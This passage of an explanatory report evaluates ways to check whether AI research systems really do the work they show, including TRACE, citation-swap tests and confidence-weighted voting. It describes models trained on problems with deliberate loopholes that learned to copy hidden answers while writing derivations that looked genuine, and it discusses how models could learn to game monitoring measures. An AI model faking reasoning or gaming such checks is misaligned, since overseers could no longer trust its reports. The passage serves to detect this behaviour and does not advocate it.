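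Ma and colleagues built a test of this kind into the training of their search agent, Proof-of-Use. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results helped and cite the ones it used. At a randomly chosen step, the training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the change in the probability that the agent calls the results helpful. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives the agent a reward of 0.6, and no change gives it no reward. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability.

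The resulting agent, Proof-of-Use, outscored a version of DeepResearcher with the same tools on all seven sets of questions, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points according to an AI judge. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its score less. On a set of biomedical questions, the extra tool reduced DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and Proof-of-Use's from 45.6 to 43.9. In the illustration where the word "content" replaced a tool's results, Proof-of-Use detected that it had found nothing and selected another tool to try.

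The gain in accuracy can't be credited to this test alone, because the training began with demonstrations from GPT-5 and also rewarded valid citations, supported answers and correct answers. The test also measures only what the agent says about the evidence. An agent could learn to call mismatched text unhelpful and still answer from memory, so a buyer should look for a change in the estimate itself.

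#### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an answer depended on the reasoning displayed with it. Its method, TRACE, cuts a reasoning trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under this curve, so a high score means that the model could have answered without most of the reasoning. A model that gets no reward before 20% of its trace and full reward from then on scores 0.8, while one that needs 90% of the trace scores 0.1.

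The researchers trained small models on maths and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Models learned to copy this answer while writing what looked like an ordinary derivation. The length of the reasoning didn't reveal the copying, because it changed in much the same way in a model trained without the loophole. TRACE flagged a response if its score was above the average for the model before training.

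One test compared TRACE with a larger model that read the traces and looked for cheating. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cheating caught with the share of accusations that are right. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on prompts that contained the answer, TRACE scored close to 1 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

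The copied answers in the maths example were correct, so TRACE detects reasoning that the answer didn't need rather than wrong answers. A research system that copied a consultancy's figure for 2050 and then wrote twenty pages appearing to derive it should get a high score whether or not the figure was accurate.

A model can also get a high score without faking effort, because the question was easy or because it kept checking after it had found the answer. Extra reasoning often helps. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy generally rose as models used more of their traces, although some answers changed from right to wrong.

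TRACE requires a reward for each early answer, which the fund doesn't have. Without an answer key, a tester could still check whether the early answers match the final one, as Tamera Lanham and others did in 2023. The tester would need the raw trace and the ability to restart the model partway through, so the supplier would probably have to run the test.

### Agreement and confidence on the same tasks

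The fund could also ignore effort and check whether repeated attempts agree. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) notes that ten attempts use roughly ten times as much computation as one. Chen and colleagues compared agreement, confidence, length and the deep-thinking ratio on the same 48 attempts per question. The table shows their results averaged over three maths competitions and a set of science questions, with token use in thousands per question.

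| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, correct | Cost | Qwen3-4B, correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random attempt | 73.5% | 5 | 72.5% | 19 |
| Majority vote of all 48 | 84.8% | 248 | 77.8% | 927 |
| Vote of the shortest half | 81.5% | 208 | 77.9% | 851 |
| Vote of the most self-certain half | 83.2% | 124 | 77.1% | 469 |
| Vote of the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio | 85.7% | 127 | 79.9% | 467 |

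Most of the improvement over a random attempt came from voting. Selecting attempts by the deep-thinking ratio added one or two percentage points and halved the compute used. However, discarding any half of the attempts early would save about as much compute. The comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 random attempts, so it can't show how much selecting by the ratio improved on a vote of that size.

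The ratio in this comparison came from only the first 50 tokens of each attempt. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 94.7% with this ratio and 94.0% with the ratio for the whole attempt, a difference of much less than one problem. A model has done very little of the work by its fiftieth token, so the early ratio may reflect how an attempt begins more than how much effort goes into it.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the self-certainty of right and wrong answers to the same question, as ranking requires, using five open models. The right answer had the higher self-certainty 61.5% of the time on average, but only 52.9% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, which is hardly better than guessing. For the same model and the same three question sets, Chen and colleagues' grouped correlations for self-certainty average 0.59. The studies differ in some details, but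 the contrast shows a measure can look strong in grouped data and be almost useless for choosing between two answers. The deep-thinking ratio also needs to be tested on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

Confidence was better at showing which questions a model would get right than which of its answers to the same question were right. When the model did better on one question than on another, its average self-certainty was higher on that question 73.3% of the time. Another confidence measure, the gap between the model's scores for its first and twentieth choices of token, ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 79.9% of all pairs but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Pooling the questions hides this difference because 99% of all pairs came from different questions.

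Zhou and colleagues used this finding to save computation. They made more attempts at questions where the model's initial confidence was low, and gave more weight in the vote to attempts that ended with high confidence. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote of 256 attempts, and used 17.6% as much computation.

Confidence is also related to length. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a confidence score called TokenProbe had correlations of 0.20 to 0.37 with accuracy in five models, and −0.23 to −0.42 with length. A high confidence score may therefore partly reflect that the answer is short.

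#### When agreement misleads

Voting works well when wrong attempts make different errors. If they share an error, more attempts make the result worse. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A majority vote among nine attempts is then right 27% of the time, and among 49 attempts only about 8%. Weighting votes by confidence may not help. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one right answer has a confidence of 2 and four identical wrong answers have 1 each, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

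Research systems could easily share an error. If six of the fund's eight systems find the same consultancy page and repeat its estimate, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the page itself. Agreement would be more informative if the logs showed that the systems had used different sources and methods.

Agreement is also hard to define for open-ended work. The fund could count two estimates within 10% of each other as matching, but that would not compare the rest of the reports. A vote would also count against a system that correctly reported something the others had missed, such as the fact that a spending survey leaves out care homes. For forty-page reports, it makes more sense to look for particular figures on which the reports disagree and then check those figures.

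### Validating a proxy for uncheckable work

The fund could test any of these measures on questions whose answers will be known later, such as next year's spending on home care in Japan. It would collect several reports on each question, record each report's score on the measure before anyone knew the outcome, and count how often the better of two reports on the same question had the higher score.

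Testing a measure of effort takes many questions. With one pair of reports per question, a measure that picks the better report 60% of the time needs about 200 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and one that is right 55% of the time needs nearly 800. Using more reports per question would reduce these numbers somewhat. A single fund probably couldn't run a test this large, but a group of buyers or a testing organisation could.

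A measure that takes more computation should also improve on one that takes less. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a test for this. For each attempt at a problem, the test subtracts the problem's average from both the measure and the logarithm of the attempt's length in tokens. It then fits a line that predicts the measure from length, and checks whether the remainder still separates right answers from wrong ones. If it doesn't, counting tokens would work as well as the measure.

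A measure that passes these tests may fail once a developer trains a model to score well on it. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would teach models to cheat in ways that show up only with the full trace, but they haven't tested this. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could encourage models to compute more deeply, which might turn their ratio into a training target. Researchers could test for this failure directly by training two copies of a model, one with the measure in its reward and one without, and comparing how well the measure picks out right answers from each. Buyers who can't run that experiment could at least repeat their own tests with every new version of a model.

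Spot checks are useful even for reports that can't be checked in full. If 10 of a report's 100 claims lack support, checking 20 claims at random will find at least one of them about 90% of the time. Both the claims and the reports have to be chosen at random. A fund that checked only reports with little visible effort would never learn how often reports showing more effort were wrong.

Even a proxy that passes all these tests may not work on a different kind of task. Zhou and colleagues found that self-certainty picked the right answer more often on the 2025 AIME than on science questions (63.8% against 58.3%), while an entropy-based measure did slightly better on science (54.7% against 52.6%). If measures differ in which subject they work better on, results from maths or science are not a safe guide to how well they will work on market reports. Training may widen the difference between tasks,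 because the same model could learn to do useful work in maths, where developers can reward correct answers, and to make a show of effort in open-ended reports.

Researchers could partly test for this by choosing a proxy on maths and science questions, then trying it on forecasts or legal questions whose outcomes the model hasn't seen. If the proxy worked on several unfamiliar kinds of task, it would be more reasonable to use it on market reports. That still wouldn't prove that it works for forecasts about 2050, because a forecast one year ahead depends largely on current spending, while one for 2050 depends much more on assumptions about prices, policy and health. Experts who check a random sample of the reports can find unsupported claims and faulty calculations, but they can't tell which of two sound sets of assumptions will be more accurate.
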